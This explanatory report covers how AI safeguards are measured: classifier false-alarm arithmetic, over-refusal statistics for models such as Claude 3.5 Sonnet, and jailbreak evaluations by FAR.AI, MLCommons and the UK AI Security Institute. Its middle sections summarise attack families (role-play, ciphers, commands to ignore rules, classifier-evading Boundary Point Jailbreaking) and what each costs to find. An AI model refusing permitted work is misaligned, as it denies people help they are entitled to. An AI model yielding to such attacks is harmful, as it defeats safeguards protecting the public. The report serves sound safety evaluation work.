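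Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost every biology query blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the model by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. By August they had rewritten its rules with detailed exemptions for harmless uses, which cut biology blocks by about 85%. People could then ask Fable about symptoms or laboratory results, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model. The broad block was a reasonable temporary measure if the danger was as serious as Anthropic believed, but the size of the later cut suggests that most of the queries it stopped were harmless.

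### How false alarms add up

Harmful requests are rare, so even a small error rate can block a lot of harmless work. Suppose a developer receives 10 million requests, of which 1,000 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones will block 990 harmful requests and about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about 1% of the blocked requests are harmful.

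Suppose the developer then lowers the cut-off until the classifier catches 99.9% of harmful requests, and the false-alarm rate rises to 5%. The classifier now stops 999 harmful requests, nine more than before, and blocks about 500,000 harmless ones, 400,000 more than before. That is about 44,000 more harmless requests blocked for each extra harmful one stopped. The change might be worth it if one of the nine would have helped someone start an epidemic, but it would be a waste if all nine concerned flaws that any public model could find.

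A second stage can improve the trade-off considerably. The stricter classifier only escalates requests, and a second one, which catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones, decides what to block. If the two make their mistakes independently, the system stops 989 harmful requests and blocks about 5,000 harmless ones. That is almost the same protection as the second classifier gives alone, with 95% fewer false alarms.

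In practice, the same request often fools more than one classifier, which reduces the benefit of combining them. Cunningham and colleagues found that the scores of a probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers, which helps explain why pairing a probe with a classifier worked well. Their system escalated about 5.5% of real traffic and refused 0.05%, close to the figures in this example.

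The calculation assumes a fixed set of harmful requests, but a blocked attacker can try again. A safeguard that catches 99% of harmful requests may therefore stop fewer than 99% of attackers.

### Evidence on over-refusal

Over-refusal is when a model declines a request it should have answered. A benchmark that contains only harmful requests can't detect this, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Scale AI's *Fortress* avoids this problem by pairing each adversarial prompt with a harmless one on a similar subject. For instance, it might pair a request for a plan to repeat a crime with a request for a historical account of that crime. A model that refuses requests based on their subject alone will do badly on the harmless prompts.

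The benchmark gives each model two scores. The risk score is the average share of a prompt's harm checklist that the model's answers fulfil, as judged by three AI models. The over-refusal score is the share of 500 harmless prompts that the model declines. Most of the named models with both scores date from 2024 and 2025, so the results are of little use for judging current products, but they show how the two kinds of error relate.

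| Model | Risk score | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.96 | 21.07% |
| OpenAI o3 | 16.01 | 7.42% |
| Claude 4 Opus, with reasoning | 24.76 | 1.89% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 30.41 | 13.16% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 74.39 | 0.49% |

The most cautious of these models refused a fifth of the harmless prompts and the most permissive refused almost none, which fits the idea of a trade-off. But the trade-off isn't fixed, since OpenAI's o3 had a risk score within the margin of error of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's and refused about a third as many harmless prompts, while Claude 3.5 Haiku did worse than o3 on both measures. Better training can evidently reduce both errors at once. The benchmark uses single messages, and each pair includes a clearly harmless prompt, so its results are less informative about requests such as the security tester's, where the same words could be legitimate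 or criminal.

Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 with and without one small safeguard, the standing instructions that the company adds on its website. The instructions raised the share of harmful prompts that the model handled safely from 94.67% to 99.53%, cutting unsafe responses by more than nine tenths. Refusals of harmless but sensitive prompts rose only from 0% to 0.34%.

But the company ran these tests without the classifiers, which probably cause most of what Fable's users experience as over-refusal. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, counting both correct blocks and false alarms. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, called the safeguards overeager and not especially precise.

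An average also hides how much more the classifiers affect some users than others. Most people never ask about viruses or exploits and will hardly notice the classifiers, while a virologist or penetration tester may find Fable useless for their main work. Sharma and colleagues noted in 2025 that false alarms were more noticeable for chemistry questions than for traffic as a whole. Anthropic says Fable 5.1 performs almost the same as Opus 4.8 on cybersecurity tests, because the classifiers consistently send those tests to Opus 4.8. The verification programmes are meant to help these specialists, but they can't help anyone the developer hasn't yet approved.

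### Removing dangerous material from training

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering the text and exercises used to train it. This appeals especially to developers of open-weight models, because an attacker can remove the other safeguards more easily than add the missing knowledge.

The News International's *Moonshot AI restricts open-weight hacking ability in new Kimi model* reports that the Chinese company Moonshot filtered hacking material out of the training for Kimi K3.1 Pro, an open-weight model released in October 2026. The company removed it from the text used midway through training and from the exercises in which the model learns by trial and error, but kept general programming material. On Moonshot's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, against 90.5% for a similar version without the filtering.

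The filtering doubled the share of the test that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%, but left most of the ability in place. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, the filtered model still did better than its predecessor. That would be expected if hacking depends heavily on general programming skill, which the company wanted to keep. The Frontier Model Forum similarly says of filtering in general that a model may work out dangerous information by combining harmless information. An attacker can also restore some of the missing knowledge by retraining the model or supplying documents in the prompt.

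Filtering also hurts defenders. Moonshot argues that open-weight models help organisations inspect and secure their own software, including neglected old systems, and the filtered model is presumably worse at this. Anthropic can widen or narrow a classifier after release and lift it for a hospital or a security firm, whereas Moonshot's filtering applies to every user. A defender who wants the missing skill has to train it back in.

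## Measuring resistance to jailbreaks

Testers measure how well safeguards resist attack by the share of attempts that succeed, the cost of finding a jailbreak, or the time an expert needs to build one. In July 2026, FAR.AI reported no universal jailbreak of GPT-5.6 Sol after trying 1,500 attacks, while the UK AI Security Institute found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests, often within hours. The findings are compatible because the two teams used different methods and had different access to the safeguards.

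### Attack success rate

The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that draw out a harmful answer:

attack success rate = harmful answers under attack ÷ all answers under attack

If a tester makes 200 attempts and gets 30 harmful answers, the attack success rate is 15%. This rate depends on the model, the requests, the attacks, the number of tries and the judge that decides which answers are harmful.

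The choice of requests can affect results even without a jailbreak. Timm and colleagues wrote two sets of 180 harmful requests for the FAR.AI tests. Requests in one set make their harmful aim obvious, while those in the other ask for dangerous technical details without mentioning a purpose. When the team sent all of them undisguised, Grok 4.5 answered 15, including seven about radiological or nuclear threats. All 15 came from the technical set, so testing with only the other set would have produced a rate of zero.

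Most of the attacks have settings, so Maple and colleagues tried each attack's documented settings on about 15 practice requests and three models, then kept the ones that worked best. This is sensible for a stress test, but it means their results are for tuned attacks. An attacker who used the same techniques carelessly would probably succeed less often.

An attacker's chance of getting past a safeguard can depend heavily on the number of tries. If the safeguard stops 99% of tries and the tries are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 tries succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%.

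Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model are rarely independent. Suppose a model always answers 1% of requests and always refuses the rest. Its average success rate for attackers is 1%, but repeating a randomly chosen request 100 times also succeeds only 1% of the time, because a request that fails once fails every time. Real models are less extreme, but a classifier that blocks a prompt once will often block it again. An attacker who learns from each refusal has better odds on later attempts, while a developer who closes suspicious accounts may stop the attacker early. The success rate for single attempts is therefore not enough to predict how often a persistent attacker would succeed.

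Some testers report the result after a fixed number of tries instead. The security company Gray Swan does this for prompt injection in its Frontier Hazard Tracker, a collection of 17 benchmarks. According to iAfrica, attackers compromised the most resistant model, Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and the most vulnerable, an open-weight model from Nvidia, 94.3% of the time. Much of the tracker concerns how models behave as autonomous agents, so it is only partly a test of jailbreaks. But its results also show that safeguards against chemical and biological misuse weaken under sustained pressure, which a test with one try per request would miss.

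### Judging the answers

Measuring resistance to jailbreaks requires deciding which answers count as harmful, but large tests produce too many answers for people to read. *JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the methods used in seven jailbreak studies. One study counted an attack as successful if the answer contained no words typical of refusals, such as "sorry". Another used a language model to decide whether the answer responded directly to the question, and a third used one to score the answer from 1 to 5 against OpenAI's usage policy. An evasive answer with no refusal words would count as a success under the first method but probably as a failure under the other two.

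Jailbreaks also make answers harder to judge, because the answer may contain a story, a persona or other material unrelated to the harmful question. Huang and colleagues built a judge that splits the answer into pieces and keeps only those that bear on the question. It revises the selection until the selection stops improving, then checks whether the remaining pieces fully answer the question. The judge matched human labels on 97.27% of 330 difficult cases. It may do less well elsewhere, because all the cases came from one older model, GPT-4o mini, and the human labellers used the same definition of success that the judge was designed to apply.

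FAR.AI used three automated judges, all running on a small OpenAI model. One scored how fully the answer complied, another how relevant it was, and the third what share of a checklist of harmful details it contained. An answer counted as a success only if it scored at least 0.75 on each of the first two and 0.5 on the checklist. The team compared the verdicts with human labels on 600 answers and found that the judges counted 2.3% of the unsuccessful attempts as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones.

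The MLCommons judges were much more prone to false alarms. When checked against human labels, they flagged 37.9% of safe answers as unsafe and missed 16.4% of unsafe ones. These false alarms make models look less safe than they are, whereas FAR.AI's errors tend to make them look safer. Success rates from the two tests therefore can't be compared directly, even if the models and attacks are the same.

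### The Resilience Gap

The MLCommons benchmark, whose version 1.0 came out in October 2026, compares eight open-weight models' answers to 264 plain requests with their answers to the same requests under attack. The testers ran twelve attacks and analysed eleven, because the judges couldn't handle the answers to the other one properly. The result is the Resilience Gap, the fall in the rate of safe answers:

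Resilience Gap = safe-answer rate on plain requests − safe-answer rate under attack

Across all eight models, the share of unsafe answers rose by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%.

The models in this average differed widely. The three smaller ones had an average gap of about 21 points. If the average weights all eight models equally, the five larger ones must have averaged roughly zero, and three of them (Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6) had negative gaps. The gap for one of the smaller models, Qwen 2.5 7B, may be too high, because the testers had also used it to choose attack settings and to write the prompts for one attack.

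The gap also varied by type of harm.

| Hazard | Unsafe, plain requests | Unsafe, under attack | Resilience Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Child sexual exploitation | 5.21% | 14.78% | 9.57 |
| Hate | 17.71% | 21.79% | 4.08 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |

The models refused plain requests about violence and weapons most reliably, but the attacks removed most of that advantage. Under attack, the unsafe rates for all eleven hazards were within eight percentage points of each other. The rates for plain requests are rough because each comes from only 192 answers, with eight models answering 24 requests per hazard. The 1.56% rate for violent crimes represents three unsafe answers.

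Role-play and template attacks had the highest success rate, at 35.7%, followed by structured formats at 32.8%. Encoding, small changes to the wording and direct commands to ignore the rules each succeeded between 12% and 15% of the time. Some models may have failed to decode the encoded requests, so the low success rate for encoding doesn't prove that the models have good defences against it.

The gap between a model's rates of unsafe answers with and without a jailbreak is misleading on its own. A model that answers 40% of requests unsafely in both cases has a gap of zero but is still unsafe. MLCommons therefore grades jailbreak resistance by comparing a model's rate of unsafe answers under attack with that of a reference model, and also reports the gap.

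The judges' errors also distort these results by an amount that is hard to estimate. The judges wrongly flagged 37.9% of the safe answers among the 859 labelled answers used to check them. At that rate, they would have flagged at least 37.9% of all answers in the benchmark, even if every answer had been safe, but they flagged only 18.65% under attack. Their false-alarm rate in the benchmark must therefore have been much lower. The labelled answers came from only 15 requests, and a single person labelled all but 40 of the answers. The published error rates are a good reason to distrust the exact percentages, but they can't be used to correct them.

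### Why a model might do better under attack

A negative gap means a model gave fewer unsafe answers when someone was trying to jailbreak it. The model may have learned to refuse anything that looks like a jailbreak, as the section on why jailbreaks work described. Maple and colleagues also suggest that the model may not have understood the altered request, or that the judges may have marked a disguised answer safe because they didn't understand it. They could not tell which explanation was right.

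The way the testers chose their requests may also have contributed. They included a plain request only if it drew unsafe answers in trials, but didn't require this of its altered versions. This rule favours plain wordings that sometimes get through or that the judges tend to flag by mistake. It could therefore have raised the unsafe rate for plain requests and narrowed the gap for every model, though it can't explain why some gaps were negative and others large.

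Testing models on harmless requests in the same disguises would help separate these explanations. A model that reacts to the style would refuse them, while one that can't read the disguise would answer with nonsense. MLCommons says it may test for refusals triggered by style in future work.

### How many requests make a jailbreak universal

MLCommons counts individual answers, whereas tests for universal jailbreaks check whether one technique works on many requests. Testers differ on how many requests it must work on. In its 2025 reward programme, Anthropic required detailed answers to all ten of its weapons questions. FAR.AI requires success on 75% of the 72 requests in a single domain, such as chemical weapons or hacking. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes a looser first check, in which an attack must work on "multiple examples", followed by longer hacking tests for promising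 attacks.

The threshold affects what a finding of "no universal jailbreak" means. A technique that gets answers to nine of ten questions would not count as universal under Anthropic's 2025 test but would easily count under FAR.AI's. One that works on 70% of requests would not count under either, although an attacker would find it very useful. FAR.AI also calls a jailbreak universal if it meets the threshold in one of five domains, so its count includes techniques that work only for hacking.

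### FAR.AI's search

FAR.AI built 1,000 attacks by combining techniques from its taxonomy at random, and had one experienced tester write another 500 by hand. Running all 1,500 on every request would have been too expensive, so the team tested them in three stages. It first tried each attack on eight requests per domain and kept those that worked on at least four. It then tried those on 24 new requests, kept the ones that worked on at least half, and ran the remaining attacks on the full set of 72.

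| Model | Universal jailbreaks, 1,000 random attacks | Universal jailbreaks, 500 expert-guided attacks | Average cost to find one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | above $14,000, if one exists |

Expert guidance made attacks on the two weaker models far more likely to be universal jailbreaks. The share rose from about 6% of random attacks to 77% of expert-guided ones on Grok 4.5, and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The expert had not tailored the attacks to any of the models. Random and expert-guided attacks succeeded in much the same places, so the expert's experience mainly helped to exploit weaknesses that random search had already exposed.

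In biology, the random search found no universal jailbreak for any of the four models, even the weaker ones. Outer filters may be part of the reason. When the team sent undisguised requests, Gemini's service blocked at least 97% of those about biology before the model generated anything, but almost none of the others. Fable 5's service blocked all of them in every domain. Other defences can also work, since GPT-5.6 Sol resisted every chemical attack even though its service blocked hardly any of the undisguised chemical requests.

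The biology result is somewhat uncertain because the judges missed a third of the true jailbreaks in that domain. If those misses were spread evenly, a technique that worked on every request would score only about 67%, below the threshold. They can't be spread that evenly, because ten expert-guided attacks passed in biology against the older Grok 4.3, but the test may still have overlooked others. There is less reason to suspect this for the two strongest models, because people who checked 200 answers from earlier Claude and GPT models confirmed no jailbreaks that the judges had missed.

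### Cost to jailbreak

FAR.AI calculated the $58 for Grok 4.5 by dividing its spending on the random search by the 63 jailbreaks it found, which implies a total of about $3,700. However, an attacker may need only one jailbreak, and this average would be the same whether the 63 were slight variations on one idea or 63 different ideas. In Appendix B of their report, Timm and colleagues therefore estimate the cost of finding the first jailbreak.

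They imagine an attacker who works through the attacks in random order, tries each on eight requests, and drops it if fewer than four succeed. The attacker tests the rest more thoroughly, on 103 requests in total, and stops at the first that proves reliable. A sample of 103 is large enough to distinguish a technique that works 85% of the time from one that works 75% of the time, with a 5% risk of wrongly accepting the weaker one and an 80% chance of recognising the stronger one. The estimate is then roughly:

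cost = price per query × queries per attack × attacks tried before success × correction for near-duplicates

If *s* is the share of attacks that survive the first screen, the average number of queries per attack is 8 + *s* × (103 − 8). The correction for near-duplicates compares the building blocks of the successful attacks. When ten successes are variations on one idea, they cluster in the pool, so an attacker searching at random takes longer to find one of them than to find one of ten scattered successes.

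For example, suppose a query costs two cents, a tenth of attacks pass the screen, and one in 50 is a universal jailbreak. Each attack takes 17.5 queries on average, or 35 cents, so trying 50 costs $17.50. If the successful attacks are so similar that the search takes three times as many attempts, the estimate rises to $52.50.

By this method, the first universal jailbreak of Grok 4.5 costs between $102 and $206, depending on the domain, and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro between $307 and $581. Both ranges exclude biology. An attacker who skipped the quick screen would pay several times as much. When Timm and colleagues varied the assumptions, the dollar figures changed a lot, but Grok was always the cheapest to break, followed by Gemini.

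The ranking of domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's launch post, puts the cost of jailbreaking Grok 4.5 in the hacking domain at $24 and calls hacking the model's weakest domain. By the Appendix B method, hacking is the most expensive of Grok's four vulnerable domains, at $206. That method gives less weight to near-duplicates and to jailbreaks that barely pass, so Grok's hacking jailbreaks may have included many of these. The post also says that $58 bought an attack that worked in every domain, but according to the full report, no attack on Grok 4.5 passed the threshold in biology.

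These figures cover only the charges for using the model and assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's software. They leave out the attacker's time and the risk that the developer closes the account, so they are more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would pay.

### What zero successes can show

A universal jailbreak may exist even when none turns up in 1,000 random attacks. If 0.3% of all possible combinations worked, a random sample of 1,000 would still miss them all with a probability of 0.997^1,000, or about 5%. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is about three divided by the number of trials. FAR.AI can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 0.3% of its combinations are universal jailbreaks of Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol.

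But the pool contains more than 100 million combinations, so the random search alone can't rule out 300,000 working jailbreaks (0.3% of 100 million), though most would presumably be variations on a few ideas. The expert's 500 failed attacks are stronger evidence of resistance, since the same attacks did so well against the other two models.

The lower limit of about $14,200 rests on the same rule. If the pool contains a universal jailbreak, someone searching at random would probably have to spend at least that much to find it. Timm and colleagues give the same limit wherever they found nothing, including for Grok in biology, so it is better read as a common floor than as an estimate for a particular model. The "hundredfold" difference in FAR.AI's headline compares this floor with the $58 average, which comes from the simpler method. When both figures come from Appendix B, the floor is about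 140 times the cost for Grok's cheapest domain, but only about 46 times the cost for Gemini's.

None of this applies to attacks outside the pool, which include all dynamic ones. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, Adam Gleave, who heads FAR.AI, says the test is deliberately not the hardest possible. Failing it is therefore much more informative than passing it, because a failure shows that mostly public techniques can break the model. A model that passes may still be vulnerable to a patient expert.

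### Expert time

The UK AI Security Institute measures how long its specialists take to find a universal jailbreak. Davies, who leads the team, compared two models released six months apart. The earlier one took about ten minutes to break with an attack that was already public, and the later one took more than seven hours. This is probably the roughly 40-fold difference that the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes for certain kinds of malicious request. Every system the institute had tested as of December 2025 remained vulnerable, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025).

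The times also varied between companies, with some of the latest models taking about 30 minutes and others about five hours. Davies attributes such differences to investment in safeguards rather than to smarter models. In data from a public attack competition, scores on a test of scientific knowledge explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. A buyer therefore can't assume that the most capable model is the hardest to jailbreak.

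The team continued to find jailbreaks in 2026. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the team took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step tasks. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) gives about the same time for what was then the newest ChatGPT model. OpenAI changed its safeguards in response, but a configuration problem prevented the institute from checking how well the final version worked.

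For GPT-5.6, OpenAI gave the institute much more information than an ordinary attacker would have. The testers could read the exact policy wording and the reasoning of the model that monitors conversations, and could see immediately whether the classifiers had flagged an attempt. They found universal hacking jailbreaks in every round. OpenAI says it worked to reproduce and fix the specific ones they reported before launch, but the institute expects further testing to find similar ones.

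Expert time comes closer than the other measures to what a determined attacker would need, but it is a rough measure. It depends on who the experts are, what they already know and how much the developer shows them. Davies says his team develops more sophisticated attacks whenever defences improve, so six hours in 2026 may represent a harder problem than seven hours in 2025. The times may also refer to different subjects, such as biology and hacking, whose safeguards are not equally strong. And a single time for each model gives little indication of how much luck affected the result, because another team might have found the same jailbreak in an hour or in a month.

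### When the measures disagree

GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are the best cases for comparing the measures, because both FAR.AI and the UK institute tested them. FAR.AI's static attacks produced no universal jailbreak of either model, but the institute's experts broke both. The difference in method is the more likely explanation, since the experts could study each refusal and change their approach. The safeguards also changed between some of these tests, which could explain part of the gap.

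At an assumed wage of $200 an hour, six hours of expert work costs $1,200, less than a tenth of FAR.AI's $14,000 floor. That floor is for an attacker who tries prepared attacks at random. The true cost could be far lower for an experienced attacker with good feedback, or higher for an amateur without FAR.AI's software.

OpenAI also searched for jailbreaks automatically, using more than 700,000 hours of GPU time. The best attack it found succeeded on 10% of the tasks in a hacking benchmark when OpenAI first tried it against the full safeguards. After further changes, its success rate fell to zero. This shows that OpenAI fixed that attack, but another search could still find one that works. On a deliberately difficult test set, OpenAI's monitoring system caught 94.8% of the dangerous biology material but only 80.6% of the dangerous hacking material, which may help explain why the institute's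 successes were in hacking.

There is also some evidence of a jailbreak after launch. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) mention a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol to help with cyberattacks. They don't say who found it, so it may be one of the institute's earlier discoveries. Either way, Gleave, who runs the organisation whose own test found nothing, evidently doesn't regard that result as proof that the model is secure.

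The MLCommons benchmark can't settle the question for these models because it tests only open-weight models, without the classifiers that surround a commercial product. It also uses only single messages and fixed attacks. However, it is broader than FAR.AI's testing, which leaves out hate, self-harm and privacy. None of these tests measures how much real harm a successful jailbreak would enable.

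The results also go out of date quickly. FAR.AI ran its final tests in the week of 13 July 2026, and all four companies have since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Gemini 4 Carbon and Grok 4.7. A newer model isn't necessarily more secure. Grok 4.5 closed the weaknesses in biology that the expert had found in Grok 4.3, but the random search found more universal jailbreaks overall for Grok 4.5 than for Grok 4.3.

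## How serious a jailbreak is

A grade for a jailbreak's seriousness has to measure what the attacker gets, as well as how easily the attacker can get past the safeguard. Attack success rates and the effort needed to find a jailbreak only measure ease. A jailbreak that works in 2% of attempts may be very serious if each success produces an exploit for a flaw that nobody else knows about. One that only produces a textbook explanation of a common website attack may be almost harmless, even if it works every time.

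Anthropic proposed such a grading scale in July 2026, and the Frontier Model Forum proposed a similar one in November. Both are drafts that depend mainly on an estimate of capability gain.

### Capability gain

Capability gain is what a jailbreak gives an attacker beyond what already available tools provide. According to Anthropic, those tools include scanners and fuzzers that search software for flaws, public collections of exploits, and similar resources open to anyone, including other AI models. If a free scanner would have found the same flaw, the gain is zero, even if the developer tried hard to block the request.

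The gain also depends on the attacker's skill, since a beginner may learn a lot from a jailbreak that gives an expert nothing new. Anthropic reserves its highest score for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, which makes sense if the worst attacks need expert skill. But a modest gain for thousands of beginners could do more damage in total than a large gain for a few experts.

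A jailbreak helps an attacker less when the model's output is unreliable. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed flaws and only three are real, the attacker still has to pick out those three, and someone who can do that may not have needed the model.

Capability gain is harder to measure than a success rate because it depends on what the attacker could have done otherwise, so assessors mostly have to estimate it. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025), nine cybersecurity experts estimated how much AI would help attackers in one scenario, discussed their disagreements and then estimated again. They still differed widely in how confident they were. Two assessors could therefore score the same jailbreak differently without either making an obvious mistake.

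### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can make a model worse at its work. If the model has to decode a cipher, stay in character and follow a page of odd instructions, it may do the actual task badly. Researchers call this loss the jailbreak tax:

jailbreak tax = (normal score − jailbroken score) ÷ normal score

A model that normally answers 80% of questions correctly, but only 60% when jailbroken, has a jailbreak tax of 25%.

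A large jailbreak tax would reassure developers, because an attacker who got past the safeguards would still get poor help. Nikolić and colleagues, who formalised the measure in 2025, tested eight attacks on Llama 3.1 and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The tax was close to zero for some attacks and above 90% for those that use another model to reword the request.

The jailbreak tax seems to shrink as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on five of Anthropic's Claude models. Most came from experienced testers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 used ciphers. The models answered multiple-choice questions from five benchmarks of biological knowledge and reasoning. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the questions and kept the best score, because a determined attacker would also look for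 the best way.

When jailbroken, Claude Haiku 4.5, the least capable model, lost 33.1% of its normal performance on average, while Claude Opus 4.6 at maximum thinking effort lost 7.7%. Even jailbroken, Opus 4.6 at this setting did better on every benchmark than Claude Sonnet 4.5 without a jailbreak. An attacker would therefore do better to jailbreak the stronger model than to use the weaker one freely, at least for questions like those in the benchmarks.

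Much of the improvement came from decoding, since the more capable models could read ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not. Longer jailbreaks also tended to reduce performance more. Both findings fit the idea that the tax comes from the extra work a jailbreak imposes, which stronger models can do more easily.

Opus 4.6's loss ranged from almost nothing on some benchmarks to about 25% on another. Across all the models, the average loss was 21.8% on the benchmark that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on the one that needed the least. Zhu and colleagues call this pattern suggestive because they compared only five benchmarks. In a preliminary test of an agentic task, in which the model works through many steps by itself, a version of Opus 4.6 without the usual refusals lost 40% on average under a selection of the jailbreaks.

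Hacking often takes many steps, so that last figure suggests that the tax may still hamper some attackers, although the test was small and concerned biology. But Anthropic has released much more capable models since Opus 4.6, and if the trend has continued, their tax is lower.

The best attacks barely reduce the model's performance. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method that Davies and colleagues published in 2026, searches for text that stops classifiers from blocking a request. The question stays unchanged, so the model has nothing to decode. The Anthropic team used the method on 25 harmful biology prompts, and between 92% and 100% of the resulting exchanges passed the company's classifier, depending on the model. With the same method, Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its performance on the benchmarks. The versions that best evaded the classifier reduced performance no more than the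 others did, so a developer can't assume that a stronger classifier will force attackers to accept worse answers.

The other attacks that often got past the classifier noticeably reduced the model's performance. One that disguised the request as part of an official safety exercise got through 84% of the time on two of the three protected models and reduced their performance by 10–14%. Some complex ciphers also got through more than half the time, but reduced performance by about a third.

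Zhu and colleagues conclude that safety cases, the structured arguments a developer makes for releasing a model, should not assume that jailbreaks will degrade the model's output. The evidence is strong on factual questions and weaker on long tasks. It comes from one company's models and from harmless questions that stand in for harmful ones, and most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat current classifiers. But developers would only have to measure the degradation for a particular model, attack and task before relying on it, which seems reasonable even if the degradation on long tasks turns out to be large.

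### Anthropic's draft scale

Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). The company intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores a jailbreak on four axes and adds up the points to get an initial level.

| Axis | What lowers the score | What raises the score |
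|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Nothing beyond existing tools (0 points) | Expert-level output, or a large speed-up for experts, with severe consequences if misused (4 points) |
| Breadth | The technique works on a single vulnerability (0 points) | It works on many targets, tasks or kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | An attack needs skilled prompting and many retries | One prompt is enough, or a second try at most |
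| Discoverability | Finding it takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret (0 points) | The technique is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be (full points) |

Capability gain and ease of weaponisation involve different skills, hacking for the first and using language models for the second. A jailbreak might take a prompting specialist a week to operate but produce work that impresses a professional hacker. It would then score high on capability gain and low on ease of weaponisation.

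If the capability gain is zero, the assessor records CJS-0 without scoring anything else. Without this rule, a famous jailbreak that reproduces textbook material would score points for being broad, easy to use and widely known. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports two of the company's examples from opposite ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks gets CJS-4, while a prompt that draws out a basic database attack found in common tutorials gets CJS-0.

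Assessors can raise the initial level at their discretion but cannot lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising it. A new critical flaw may have been discovered. The developer may have no quick way to fix the jailbreak because it exploits an ability fundamental to the model. Or the jailbreak may be more dangerous when combined with other unfixed weaknesses.

A technique that a researcher reports in confidence scores zero on discoverability, but it would get full points if the researcher published it. This is sensible, since publication makes an attack more likely, but it also gives a developer who wants a low grade one more reason to keep researchers quiet.

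### The same flaw in 2021 and today

Anthropic uses a software flaw called Log4Shell to show how the baseline works. The flaw was in Log4j, free software that many Java programs use to record events. According to IBM's *What is Log4Shell?*, it let attackers run almost any code on an affected system, and about 10% of all digital assets were vulnerable when researchers discovered it in late 2021. It has the maximum score of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the usual rating scale for software flaws.

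In the example, someone jailbreaks an imaginary model and gets it to find Log4Shell. If this happens in December 2021, before any other tool can find the flaw, the capability gain is large and the jailbreak is severe. Today, the gain is zero because every scanner can already detect Log4Shell. The assessor therefore stops at the first axis and records CJS-0, even though the model's output is the same as in 2021.

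This correctly answers how much danger the jailbreak adds, but the flaw itself is still dangerous. IBM cites a US government finding that the flaw remains among the most commonly exploited, because so many vulnerable copies are still in use. A criminal who learned of it from a jailbroken model could break into a company that had never patched its software. The jailbreak would still get CJS-0, because the same criminal could have used a scanner instead.

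The example is also easier than most real cases, because the date Log4Shell became public and the tools that can detect it are well known. For a newly found flaw, an assessor has to work out whether another model could also have found it, and a few failed attempts with other models don't prove that none could.

### The Frontier Model Forum's draft

The Forum, whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, wants one scale that every developer can use. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, the Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework is open for comment until 21 December 2026, and the Forum advises against relying on it before then.

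The framework has four components, each scored from zero to three. Capability gain and capability scope make up a jailbreak's severity, while ease of deployment and ease of discovery make up its likelihood. The assessor adds severity and likelihood to reach a rating from low to critical. The four components correspond closely to Anthropic's axes, and the Forum's baseline also moves as other tools improve.

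Anthropic gives its top score for capability gain to expert-level output, whereas the Forum gives its top score, three points, when a jailbroken model can attack about as well as the same kind of model without safeguards. The Forum's description fits any jailbreak that barely reduces the model's capability, and the results from Zhu and colleagues suggest that the best jailbreaks of strong models would often qualify. A complete jailbreak of a weak model would also fit, even though it gives attackers nothing new. The Forum presumably means such a case to score zero, since it treats capability gain as a limit on the rest of the rating.

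The Forum's definition of scope is also more concrete. A jailbreak gets three points if it works in at least two unrelated categories of cyberattack, such as finding flaws and writing malware, without being redesigned. It gets zero if it works for only one action or target and nobody can adapt it.

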